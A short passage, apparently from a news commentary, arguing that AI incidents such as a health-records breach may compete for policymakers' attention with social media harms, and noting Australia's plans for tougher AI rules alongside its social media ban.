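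The incidents also don't show why people fear AI, or whether that fear has drawn attention away from the harms of existing platforms. They could make the competition for attention worse. When AI risk was mostly about the future, officials could put it off while they dealt with social media feeds, but they have to respond to a breach of health records within days. Australia's government is now planning tougher rules for AI while it tries to make its social media ban work.
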